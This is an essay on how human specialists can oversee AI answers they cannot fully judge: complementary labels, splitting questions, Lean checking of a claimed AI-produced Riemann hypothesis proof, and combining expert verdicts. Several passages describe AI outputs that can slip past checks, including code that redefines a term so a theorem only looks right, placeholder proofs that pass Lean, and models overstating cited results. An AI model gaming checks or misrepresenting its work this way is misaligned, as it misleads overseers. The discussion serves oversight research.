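Sometimes a router finds the right specialists, but none of them can tell whether the AI's answer is correct. Suppose an AI diagnoses a patient with puzzling symptoms. A cardiologist who doesn't know what the disease is may still be sure it isn't heart disease, and a pathologist may be able to confirm one step of the AI's reasoning without following the rest. Overseers can use this partial knowledge to eliminate wrong answers, or they can split the question into parts that different specialists can judge.

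### Ruling answers out

A complementary label rules out one answer without identifying the correct one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure an AI's accuracy from such labels. Each question has K possible answers, each in a different specialist's field. The router sends each question to one of the K specialists at random, who judges only whether the correct answer lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the overseers have a reference answer. If the specialist says no, they have a complementary label and check whether the AI chose the rejected answer.

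Let q be the share of rejected answers that the AI avoided. This share is usually higher than the AI's accuracy, A, because the AI can avoid the rejected answer and still be wrong. If the AI is right, it always avoids the rejected answer. If it is wrong, it has chosen one of the K − 1 wrong answers, and the specialist was equally likely to have rejected any of them. The AI therefore chooses a rejected answer with probability

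1 − q = (1 − A) / (K − 1),

and rearranging gives

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

If each question has four options and the AI avoids 90% of the rejected answers, its estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 0.7, or 70%.

A complementary label contains less information than a reference answer. Yin and colleagues calculate that overseers need 1 + (K − 2)/A complementary labels to match the precision of one reference answer. The table shows how quickly that number grows.

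| Options (K) | AI's accuracy (A) | Rejected answers avoided (q) | Complementary labels worth one reference answer | Change in the estimate if q is off by 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 3.9 | 3 points |
| 4 | 20% | 73.3% | 11 | 3 points |
| 16 | 70% | 98% | 21 | 15 points |
| 16 | 20% | 94.7% | 71 | 15 points |

With 16 options, even an AI that is always wrong avoids 93.3% of the rejected answers. Raising its accuracy from 0% to 100% raises q by less than 7 points, so it takes many labels to tell a good AI from a bad one.

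With 16 options, the occasional "yes" is more valuable than all the rejections combined. A randomly chosen specialist is the right one in 1 of 16 cases, so 16 questions yield on average one reference answer and 15 complementary labels, each of which rules out one option. If the AI is right 20% of the time, those 15 labels together are worth about a fifth of a reference answer. With four options and 70% accuracy, the three complementary labels that accompany each reference answer are together worth almost four-fifths of one. Yin and colleagues therefore combine the two kinds of label and give more weight to whichever provides the more precise estimate.

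They tested the method mainly on GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model. On medical exam questions, 300 complementary labels gave an average estimate of 92.7% over three runs, the same as the model's accuracy on the full set. On MMLU-Pro, a broad academic test, the average estimate was 77% and the actual accuracy was 78%, but the three runs had a standard deviation of over 12 points. The method performed worst when a model had to assign Japanese financial reports to one of 16 industries. With 496 reports, complementary labels alone gave an estimated accuracy of 11% with a standard error of about 16 points. Expanding the set to 3,269 reports reduced the standard error to about 6 points.

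Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to guide an automated search for better ways of combining language models. On three tests, the resulting systems did better than seven designed by hand. The team ran each search with q and with the corrected estimate and reported whichever worked better, so the reported scores are probably a little too high.

No specialist took part in any of these experiments, which is their main limit. The team generated the labels from known answers by picking a wrong option at random, so every rejection was correct. Real specialists make mistakes, and the formula multiplies any bias in q by K − 1. Suppose there are 16 options, the AI is right 70% of the time, and specialists fail to recognise a fifth of the cases that belong to their own field. Some of their rejections then count against an AI that was right. The measured q falls only from 98% to 97.1%,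 but the estimated accuracy falls from 70% to about 57%.

The router can also bias the estimate if it picks the specialist whose field best matches the question. When that specialist rejects an answer, it is likely to be a tempting one, which the AI is also more likely to choose when it errs. Suppose there are four options, the AI is right 70% of the time, and its wrong answers match the rejected one half the time instead of a third. The AI then chooses a rejected answer in 15% of cases instead of 10%, and the estimate of its accuracy drops to 55%. If the router instead picked specialists whose rejected answers the AI would never choose, the estimate would rise to 100%. A hospital that normally sends each question to the best judge would therefore have to assign some questions at random.

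A good estimate of the AI's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it is right about a particular patient. If the AI is right 70% of the time and a randomly chosen specialist rejects one of the other three answers, the chance that the AI is right rises only to 0.7/0.9, or 78%. If the specialists in all three other fields reject the answers in their fields, the AI's answer must be right, as long as none of them is mistaken and the list of options is complete.

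The list may well be incomplete outside an exam. Yin and colleagues suggest using their method to trace software faults by asking each component's engineers whether the fault lies there. If they all say no, one of them may be wrong, but the fault may also come from how two components interact.

### Splitting a question into parts

Factored cognition means breaking a hard question into smaller ones that people or AI systems can answer separately. In 2018 Paul Christiano, Buck Shlegeris and Dario Amodei proposed iterated amplification, a training method based on this idea. A person splits a question into parts, an AI helps with each part, and the AI then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, so that it can help with harder questions in the next round. In 2021 Jeff Wu and colleagues used a similar approach to summarise whole books. A model summarised short passages and then summarised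 the summaries, which let people check a single step without reading the book. More recently, Xu and colleagues tested a related method, subtask delegation.

Small error rates add up when a question has many parts. Suppose five specialists each judge one part of a report and are each right 95% of the time. If their errors are independent, all five are right only

0.95⁵ = 77%

of the time. To make all five right 95% of the time, each specialist would have to be right about 99% of the time. Shared errors would actually help here, because the mistakes would cluster in fewer reports, but the chance that all five are right could never exceed 95%.

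If one part of the report is faulty, the specialist responsible for it still has a 95% chance of noticing. But if the report has no faults, there is a 23% chance that at least one of the five specialists will object to something that is fine.

Specialists can also give five correct verdicts yet miss an error that lies between the parts, like the one about missed visits in the dosing report. Mathematicians found a similar error when they tested AI models on ten unpublished research problems. Howlett (2026), in *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, reports that models would cite a result from the literature as if it were stronger than it is. An expert on the cited result could confirm that it is true, and an expert on the new argument could confirm that the conclusion follows from the result as the model quoted it. Neither would find the mistake unless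 somebody compared the quoted result with the original.

These comparisons can outnumber the parts. Five parts form 10 pairs and 20 parts form 190, although in many pairs the parts won't affect each other. A manager can narrow down the pairs by asking each specialist to write down what their verdict assumes. The statistician in the dosing example would write that the missed visits are unrelated to the drug, and the router could send that assumption to the cardiologist. This catches only the assumptions that specialists know they are making.

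### Checking a proof that nobody understands

Mathematicians recently faced an extreme example of work that no one could judge as a whole. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had developed with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann formulated in 1859, states that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood "trivial" ones. The zeta function encodes the prime numbers.

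*A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes a proof with around 819,000 theorems and lemmas (intermediate results) and no comments in its 17 million lines of code. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this checking.

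Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London published a blog post, *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), with four questions to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by an AI.

**Does the formal statement match the informal one?** Answering this takes someone who knows both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The Riemann hypothesis was a fairly easy case because its formal statement takes only a couple of lines and is part of Mathlib, a library of mathematics that human experts check carefully. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described the statement more than a year before there was a proof.

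Other theorems are much harder to state. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, which an AI system recently proved in Lean, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. Sometimes the formal statement is of a different theorem. OpenAI released Lean code for 290 of its results in October 2026, and in about 38 cases the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did.

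Anyone with a powerful enough computer can check **whether the code compiles**, even if they know no number theory. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean code proving Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to vouch for the proof until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores. Dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and got identical files for further checking.

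**Does the code prove the theorem as stated?** An AI could, for example, redefine a term somewhere in millions of lines of code so that the final theorem only looks like the Riemann hypothesis. People who know Lean's software can test for this without following the argument. Volunteers put the theorem's statement in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement.

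**Does the proof exploit a bug in the kernel?** *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) lists this as the last of Buzzard's questions. Lean has had a bug that could let a false proof through. Building an independent checker takes experts in logic and software, but other people can then run it. Several such checkers accepted the claimed Riemann proof, including two that have themselves been formally proved unable to accept a false proof.

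*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker finished in 28 minutes and another in just over three. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so an AI from the company behind the proof also helped to check it. This would be a serious weakness if no one else had tested the proof, but he published the files and instructions so that others could repeat the work.

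The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) went through Buzzard's questions one by one and certified that the statement and the proof are correct. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Yet Maier points out that nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end.

Lean also splits a problem into parts, but it avoids the difficulties that human judges face. If people checked the 819,000 theorems and lemmas separately, with 99.999% accuracy on each, they would have only about a 0.03% chance of getting all of them right. Lean's kernel applies the same fixed rules to every step, so its accuracy doesn't decline as the proof gets longer. It also checks the connections between the parts. A proof can use an earlier theorem only as it was proved, so an AI can't rely on a stronger version,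 as the models in Howlett's article did.

A formal proof can still fail to match the text that accompanies it. Torres describes an October 2026 paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. They found that the Lean proof didn't correspond to the written one, so a successful check of the code might be no evidence that the written argument was correct. The Riemann proof had no published prose version, so this mismatch could not occur.

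### A proof that specialists could read

Six months earlier, mathematicians had checked another famous AI result by reading it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He came to believe the number could grow only slightly faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model proved him wrong by finding arrangements with at least n^(1+ε) such pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. In one version of the argument, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, but any fixed positive value is enough to disprove his conjecture.

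In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), nine mathematicians present a shorter version of the proof and add their own comments, which show that they differed in what they could judge. OpenAI had asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the kind of number theory it used, and he soon decided it was correct. But he had little experience with the unit-distance problem and left it to others to judge how interesting the result was. Noga Alon explained that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had probably thought about the problem. Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, who both wrote about the number theory, had never come across the problem before.

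Timothy Gowers wrote that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the proof in detail. He would still have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal. He depended on his colleagues for the details, much as the physicists in Hardwig's example depended on theirs.

By reading the proof, the mathematicians learned much more than whether it was correct. Will Sawin saw how to simplify the AI's construction and explained why it would be hard to extend the method to two related problems. Wood noticed that the AI's paper didn't properly cite closely related earlier work. None of Buzzard's four checks could have produced these findings.

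But people can check a proof by reading it only if it is short enough. Victor Wang noted that the complete argument takes just a few pages for someone who has studied algebraic number theory for a semester or two. He thought people might have been less willing to check the details if it had been even a bit longer. No group of nine could have read 250,000 pages this way.

### Why most fields have no such checker

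Even in mathematics, Lean can build only on what someone has already translated into its language. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) describes two attempts to formalise the unit-distance proof. In one, Lean's libraries lacked the number theory the proof needed, and an automated system filled the gap with placeholders that passed Lean's checks but proved nothing. In the other, a team completed a formal version by listing the two deepest results it needed as unproven assumptions. This at least shows readers which results specialists still need to judge.

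Most other fields lack exact statements to check. Mathematicians agree on what it means for a zero to lie on a line, but doctors have no comparable definition of a "minor" side effect, and patients may disagree with them about what counts as one. A medical conclusion also depends on facts about the world, which nobody can derive from axioms.

Formal checking can still cover some of the reasoning in such fields. According to the Lean project's website, new libraries for mathematical statistics and economic theory appeared in 2026. With a library like this, a computer might confirm that the dosing report's statistical method is sound under the statistician's assumption. It couldn't establish why patients missed the final visit. A computer might also prove that the code follows the analysis plan, but the plan itself may leave those patients out.

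Park proposes requiring AI systems that carry out consequential reasoning to state the claims a decision depends on in a form that a machine can check. Independent tools could then test those claims without relying on the AI's explanation. He acknowledges that a valid proof can still rest on false premises or answer a badly specified question. For the dosing report, these tools would do some of the programmer's and the statistician's work. The cardiologist would still have to judge whether fainting kept patients at home, and the patients' representative would have to judge how much tiredness is worth putting up with.

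## How do separate verdicts become one decision?

The hospital's cardiologist has judged the side effects and its statistician has judged the data, but somebody has to turn their verdicts into a decision about the dose. Judgment aggregation is the theory of how a group combines its members' judgments on connected questions into one consistent set. A majority vote is enough to settle a single yes-or-no question, but majority votes on connected questions can contradict one another.

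Suppose the hospital should approve the dose if and only if two premises are true: the data support this dose over a lower one, and the side effects are minor for someone with a weak heart. Three judges consider both premises and then whether to approve the dose.

| | The data support the dose | The side effects are minor | Approve the dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
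| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's are not, because each premise has the support of two of the three judges, but two of the three reject the dose. Philosophers call this a discursive dilemma. In 1986, Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described how it arises in courts, where each element of a legal claim may have majority support even though most of the judges vote to dismiss the claim.

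### Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

The hospital can avoid the contradiction by having the judges vote on only some of the questions. In the conclusion-based procedure, they vote on the dose alone, and they reject it. In the premise-based procedure, they vote on each premise and derive the decision from the results, so the same three opinions lead them to approve it.

As List (2005) explains in *Group knowledge and group rationality*, he and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can meet three conditions and always give complete and consistent answers to connected questions. The conditions are that the rule must accept any combination of consistent individual judgments, give every member equal weight, and settle each question in the same way, using only the members' answers to that question. The premise-based procedure drops the last condition because it derives the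 answer about the dose from the answers to other questions. A committee could instead announce a judgment only where everyone agrees, but the three judges in the table do not all agree on any question, and the hospital has to give its patients some dose.

The premise-based procedure also gives power to whoever chooses the premises. If the chair chooses the data and the dose, the group accepts the data and rejects the dose by majority vote, which implies that the side effects are not minor, even though two of the three judges called them minor.

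The two procedures make different mistakes. Suppose three generalists are each right about each premise 70% of the time, with independent errors. If both premises are true, each generalist accepts both only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time, so a vote on the dose approves it 48.5% of the time. Adding more generalists would make this worse, because each is more likely than not to reject a good dose. On a single premise they are better than chance, so the Condorcet jury theorem works in their favour. Three of them get a premise right 78.4% of the time, and get both right

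0.784² = 61.5%

of the time. List shows that when the conclusion needs two premises, judges must be right about each one more than 71% of the time before large groups can safely vote on the conclusion. With three premises the figure is 79%, and by the same formula it is 87% with five.

### Giving each premise to its specialists

List's "distributed premise-based procedure" also gives up equal weight. Each subgroup specialises in a different premise and votes only on that premise, and the group derives the conclusion from the results. A subgroup can be one person. If the statistician and the cardiologist are each right 90% of the time about their own premise, they get both right 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time.

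| | Approves the dose when both premises are true | Approves the dose when one premise is false |
|---|---|---|
| Three generalists vote on the dose | 48.5% | 11.4% |
| Three generalists vote on each premise | 61.5% | 16.9% |
| One specialist decides each premise | 81% | 9% |

With two verdicts from specialists, the hospital approves more good doses and fewer bad ones than with six from generalists. If it has only generalists, it will approve more good doses by voting on the premises than by voting on the dose itself, but it will also approve more bad ones. A hospital that is mainly worried about dangerous doses might therefore prefer to vote on the dose.

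Specialisation leaves fewer people to vote on each premise, so it has to make them more reliable. List calculates that if 50 people who are each right 60% of the time split into two groups of 25, their reliability has to rise to about 64% to compensate. If 52 people who are each right 75% of the time split into four groups, it has to rise to 91%. List concludes that a small improvement typically suffices, which fits the rise of about 4 points in the first case but hardly the 16-point rise in the second.

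All these figures assume that errors are independent, both between people and between premises. The 81% doesn't depend much on this, because two specialists who are each right 90% of the time must both be right in 80% to 90% of cases, however their errors are related. Shared errors are more dangerous when both premises are false. Independent specialists would then approve the dose 1% of the time, but if they always made their errors together, because a faulty summary of the trial misled them both, they would approve it 10% of the time.

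The premises also have to settle the conclusion. In List's main example, a committee judges whether air pollution exceeds a threshold and whether pollution above that threshold makes people ill. He acknowledges that these judgments aren't always enough, because people may have a raised risk of illness even if pollution is below the threshold. The dosing report had a similar gap, because nobody asked why patients missed the final visit.

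### When the experts' verdicts contradict the experts

Giving specialists the final say on their own premises can produce another contradiction. *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) illustrates it with a committee on global warming, but it can also arise in the trial with the missed visits. In that trial, the recommended dose was better than the lower one only if more than 8 of the 20 missing patients had improved.

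Let p be the claim that few of the missing patients improved, and q the claim that the lower dose is better. The cardiologist (A) has the final say on p, and the statistician (B) has the final say on "if p, then q".

| | p: few of the missing patients improved | If p, then q | q: the lower dose is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, the cardiologist | Yes | No | No |
| B, the statistician | No | Yes | No |
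| Verdict of the expert on that question | Yes | Yes | |

The cardiologist thinks that few of the missing patients improved, but suspects that the lower dose did well only because its patients started out healthier. The statistician finds no such difference between the groups, but assumes that most of the missing patients improved. Both therefore reject the lower dose. Yet the cardiologist's expert verdict, p, and the statistician's, "if p, then q", together imply that the lower dose is better.

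Dietrich and List prove that, when the questions are connected, no procedure can rule out such inconsistent results if it accepts any consistent set of judgments from each person, gives at least two people the final say on a question each, and adopts every unanimous judgment. Roughly, questions are connected if accepting some answers can make two others incompatible, even though either would have been acceptable alone. Here, once the group has rejected q, it can accept p or "if p, then q", but not both. Replacing the two people with two teams doesn't help, even if a team gets the final say only when all its members agree. The theorem generalises a result that the economist Amartya Sen published in 1970, about conflicts between individual rights and unanimous preferences.

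The hospital could overrule the unanimous judgment, but it would then prescribe a dose that neither specialist thinks is best. If it instead let unanimity override the expert verdicts, the cardiologist's amateur view of the statistics would help defeat the statistician's professional one, which is the trespassing Levy warned about.

The clash also disappears if even one judge defers to the others on their questions. If the cardiologist adopts the statistician's view of "if p, then q", the cardiologist has to accept q, and the two no longer reject it unanimously. More generally, a consistent judge who adopts every expert's verdict can't join the others in a judgment that contradicts those verdicts, but that judge has stopped checking anyone else's work. A judge who abstains on everything outside their own field also prevents the clash, but can't warn the hospital that the conclusion looks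 wrong. Dietrich and List point out that nobody can count on having such people in the group. They also show that experts can safely have the final say on questions that are not connected, but they regard such cases as rare. In the dosing report, every question bears on the same dose.

The distributed procedure hides the disagreement instead of resolving it, because nobody asks the specialists about the conclusion. A hospital could follow the procedure but also ask each specialist what they think of the resulting dose, without counting the answers as votes. If both reject the dose, one of them may be mistaken about the other's field, or the list of premises may lack something they both know. Either possibility is worth discussing before a patient takes the drug.

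### Weighing judges of known reliability

When several judges answer the same question, the hospital can give the more reliable ones more weight. If a judge is right with probability r, the best weight for that judge's vote is the log-odds,

w = ln(r / (1 − r)).

*Gradient Descent for Sparse Rank-One Matrix Completion for Crowd-Sourced Aggregation* (Ma, Olshevsky and colleagues, 2019) traces this rule to papers from 1981 and 1984. The rule follows from how evidence accumulates. A "yes" from a judge who is right 90% of the time multiplies the odds of "yes" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, and a "yes" from one who is right 70% of the time by about 2.3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the two judges get weights of 2.20 and 0.85. A judge who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight because their "yes" is evidence for "no".

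One specialist who is right 90% of the time therefore outweighs two generalists who are each right 70% of the time (combined weight 1.69), but not three (2.54). Adding three such generalists to the specialist, with the correct weights, raises accuracy from 90% to 91%.

These weights assume that "yes" and "no" were equally likely before anyone voted. If an AI's recommendations have been right 90% of the time, that record adds 2.20 in favour of its latest one. If a specialist who is also right 90% of the time objects, and the specialist's errors are independent of the AI's, the chances are even and the hospital would need a second opinion to break the tie.

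The same arithmetic can help decide whether to overrule a unanimous judgment. Dietrich and List leave that question open because the answer depends on how competent everyone is. Suppose each specialist is right 90% of the time in their own field and 60% in the other's, their errors are independent, and each premise was equally likely to be true or false. The cardiologist's vote for p has a weight of 2.20 and the statistician's vote against it has a weight of 0.41, which gives p an 86% chance of being true. The figure for "if p, then q" is the same. If the lower dose is better only when both premises are true, there is a 73% chance that it is better, although both specialists reject that conclusion. If they are instead right 80% of the time in each other's fields, the chance drops to 48%. The case for overruling specialists is strongest when they know little about each other's subjects.

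Log-odds weights don't correct for shared errors. When Kohli weighted nine AI judges by their accuracy, the panel's accuracy rose only from 72.0% to 72.2%. Human judges may be more independent. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, about twice the estimate for the nine models, though the annotators were not specialists.

### Estimating reliability from agreement

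The hospital may not know how reliable its judges are, because it has no reference answers. Dawid and Skene addressed this problem in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979), using the case of patient records, where clinicians may disagree and nobody knows the truth. Their model gives each judge an error table, which lists how often the judge gives each answer when a particular answer is true. A computer can start by treating the most common verdict on each question as correct and estimating every judge's error table from that. It then uses the tables to recalculate how likely each answer is, giving more weight to judges who seem reliable, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing.

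It may seem impossible to learn who is right just from who agrees with whom, but three judges are enough in a simple case. Suppose each judge is equally reliable whether the true answer is "yes" or "no", and their errors are independent. Define a judge's skill as s = 2r − 1, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Ma and colleagues show that for any two judges,

share of agreements − share of disagreements = s₁ × s₂.

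If A and B agree on 74% of questions, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%, the three products are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying A's two products and dividing by the third gives

s_A² = (0.48 × 0.32) / 0.24 = 0.64.

A's skill is therefore 0.8, so A is right 90% of the time. The same method gives 80% for B and 70% for C. *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (2016) uses trios like this one to estimate the reliability of each member of a larger group.

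The same agreement rates would also fit three judges who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, so the method has to assume that the judges are right more often than wrong overall. It can also go badly wrong when judges share errors. Suppose three statisticians are each right 80% of the time, but two of them are always right or wrong together on half the questions and err independently on the rest. Those two agree on 84% of questions, and each agrees with the third on 68%. The formula then estimates their accuracy at 91% each and the third's at 72%, so the judge who provides the most independent check gets the least weight. Something similar may have happened in Kohli's study, where Dawid and Skene's method was right 70.7% of the time on the main set of questions, slightly less often than a simple majority vote. On another set, it was right 89.5% of the time, against 88.7% for the majority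 vote.

With little data, the method can also estimate that a judge never makes mistakes. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, observe that it often estimates probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, even in Dawid and Skene's original paper. A judge with an estimated reliability of 100% would get an infinite log-odds weight and overrule everyone else. Pullin and colleagues' software, demonstrated on ratings by anaesthetists and dentists, avoids this by starting with a weak assumption about each judge, equivalent to about eight past verdicts, 60% of them right. A judge who then gets ten out of ten would have an estimated reliability of about 82%.

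### How much the judges need to overlap

None of this works if the cardiologist judges only questions about the heart and the statistician only questions about the data, because they never get to agree or disagree. Two judges are not enough either, even if they share thousands of questions. If they agree 74% of the time, one may be right 90% of the time and the other 80%, or one 98% and the other 75%.

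Ma and colleagues work out exactly which patterns of overlap are enough to recover the judges' reliability. They treat the judges as a network, with a line between every two who regularly answer the same questions. If the lines connect all the judges, their reliability can be recovered only if some of the lines form a loop with an odd number of judges, such as a triangle. If a hospital always pairs a cardiologist with a pharmacist, every loop has an even number of judges. The hospital then can't tell whether it has good cardiologists and mediocre pharmacists or the reverse, however many questions they share. Letting two of the pharmacists judge the same questions would solve the problem. For 20 judges, as few as 20 overlapping pairs out of a possible 190 can be enough.

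However, this result assumes that a judge is equally reliable on every question, and specialists are not. If a cardiologist and a programmer both check some code, how often they agree helps us estimate how well the cardiologist judges code, but not how well the cardiologist judges hearts. Each field therefore needs its own odd loop, which requires at least three people who can judge the same questions in that field.

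The judges also need to answer enough of the same questions for their reliability to be estimated well. If three cardiologists are each right 80% of the time and all answer the same n yes-or-no questions, the standard error of each estimated reliability is about 61/√n percentage points. That is about 9 points with 50 shared questions, 6 with 100 and 4 with 200. Results from AI judges suggest that they need similar numbers of shared questions. Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, combined the ratings of 30 random panels of five models and compared the results with human ratings. With 50 shared items, Dawid and Skene's method did worse than a plain average on all three datasets. With 100 or 200, it did about as well as the average. Ahn's own method, which estimates fewer numbers for each judge, did slightly better than Dawid and Skene's at every size.

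When the hospital can get reference answers, it needs fewer questions to measure how reliable its judges are. For judges who are right 80% of the time, 100 questions with reference answers measure reliability about as precisely as 230 shared questions without them. Reference answers can also expose errors that all the judges share, which can't be found by checking whether the judges agree. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to measure accuracy and find these shared errors. They also tested a program that used 100 such examples from each of eight datasets to choose between a plain majority vote and more elaborate rules, and it chose the majority vote every time.

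Suppose three cardiologists divide 2,000 questions a year between them, with one verdict on each. If all three judge a random 200 of those questions, the hospital needs 400 extra verdicts, or 20% more work, to estimate each cardiologist's reliability to within about 4 percentage points. The sample has to be random because a cardiologist's record on the hardest questions may differ from their record on the rest. The 200 shared questions also benefit from having three judges. A hospital with only one or two cardiologists would have to borrow others for the shared questions, or test its own on cases whose outcomes it already knows.

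## Which parts of a decision should not be left to specialists?

A hospital can measure how often its cardiologists are right and still not know how sure each one must be before calling a dose safe. Cardiologists are never certain, so a yes-or-no verdict depends partly on how much doubt they will tolerate. Two cardiologists who both see an 85% chance that the dose is safe may give opposite verdicts because one is more cautious. Dawid and Skene's method would give them different error tables, even though they agree on the probability.

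### How sure is sure enough?

Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid such choices. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Someone checking that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient should demand more confidence than someone checking a batch of belt buckles for defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk, the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

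Suppose that approving a safe dose gains G, approving an unsafe one costs L, and rejecting the dose changes nothing because patients stay on their current treatment. If p is the probability that the dose is safe, approval does more good than harm on average when pG is greater than (1 − p)L, which means

p > L / (L + G).

The table applies this rule to a cardiologist's estimate of 85%.

| Cost of approving an unsafe dose, compared with the gain from a safe one | Approve only above | Decision at 85% |
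|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Approve |
| 4 times | 80% | Approve |
| 9 times | 90% | Reject |
| 19 times | 95% | Reject |

The 85% chance that the dose is safe comes from cardiology, but nothing in cardiology determines whether an unsafe dose is four or nine times as bad as a safe one is good. At 85%, approval makes sense if that ratio is below about 5.7, so the board and the patients' representative only have to decide whether it is above or below that figure.

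### Reporting a probability instead of a verdict

In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, Jeffrey (1956) replied to Rudner that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that is probably free of live virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child, so a single verdict would be wrong for one of them. Always using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it would deny the monkey a vaccine that is good enough for it.

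An AI's report may also inform several decisions. The hospital might accept an 85% chance of safety for patients on a monitored ward but not for patients who live alone. If the cardiologist reports the probability, the hospital can use it for both decisions.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 85% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 85%, which again requires deciding that the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he admitted that this and other difficulties might be fatal to his view. In practice, the objection matters most when the estimate is close to the threshold. If the cardiologist could as easily have said 80% as 85%, a hospital with a 90% threshold would reject the dose either way, but at a hospital with an 82% threshold, the cardiologist's choice of number would determine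 whether the dose is accepted. Steele's *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* defends a strengthened version of Rudner's argument and concludes that scientific advisers can't avoid value judgments.

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, finds such judgments much earlier, when scientists choose methods, classify data and interpret results. When scientists test a chemical on animals, for example, they choose how large a difference must be to count as a real effect. A strict standard produces fewer false alarms, which impose needless costs on industry, but it misses more real harms, which endangers public health. A larger study would reduce both errors, but Douglas puts the cost of a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats at roughly $3 million.

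Her main example is a study of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, that toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. Pathologists have classified the study's rat liver slides at least three times: for the original study, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 for the paper industry. They counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists who did the 1990 review had new standard categories but still disagreed, so they settled cases by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after that review.

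Dioxin looks safer if a pathologist calls every borderline growth harmless than if they call every one cancerous. Hiding each rat's dose from the pathologists would normally keep such leanings from distorting the comparison. But the livers of rats on the two higher doses showed visible damage, so the pathologists could tell which rats those were. Most of the borderline growths were in those rats.

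The dosing report contains a similar choice. In the trial with the missed visits, the recommended dose looks better than the lower one if the statistician leaves out the 20 missing patients, and worse if they all count as failures. The statistician makes that choice before anyone reports a probability. Leaving the patients out risks approving a worse dose, and counting them as failures risks rejecting a better one.

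Jeffrey's division of labour is still useful, because it takes the decision about acceptable risk away from the cardiologist and gives it to people who can discuss it openly. But the hospital needs more than a probability from its specialists. It should also ask them which choices they could reasonably have made differently, and what the result would then have been.

Douglas argues that values can help determine how much evidence specialists demand, but that wanting a claim to be true is never evidence for it. A cardiologist who asks for stronger proof about a drug because fainting could kill someone is weighing the consequences of a mistake, while one who overlooks fainting because they like the drug is biased.

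### Are there specialists in right and wrong?

If setting the threshold requires a value judgment, a router might send the question to a specialist in values. Many hospitals already have ethics committees and consultants, but philosophers have long disputed whether anyone deserves to be treated as a moral expert.

In Pierson and Gibert's podcast episode *Sarah McGrath*, McGrath, a philosopher, distinguishes two reasons for adopting someone else's moral opinion. One is that the other person knows more of the facts or is less personally involved. A student can reasonably believe a history professor about which Nazi was the worst, because the professor knows what each of them did. The other is that the person's moral judgment seems better, and relying on someone only for this reason is "pure" moral deference. McGrath's example is a man who knows all about factory farming and can't see anything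 wrong with eating meat, but believes it is wrong because his wife says so. This seems odd, although it wouldn't seem odd for him to rely on her sense of direction.

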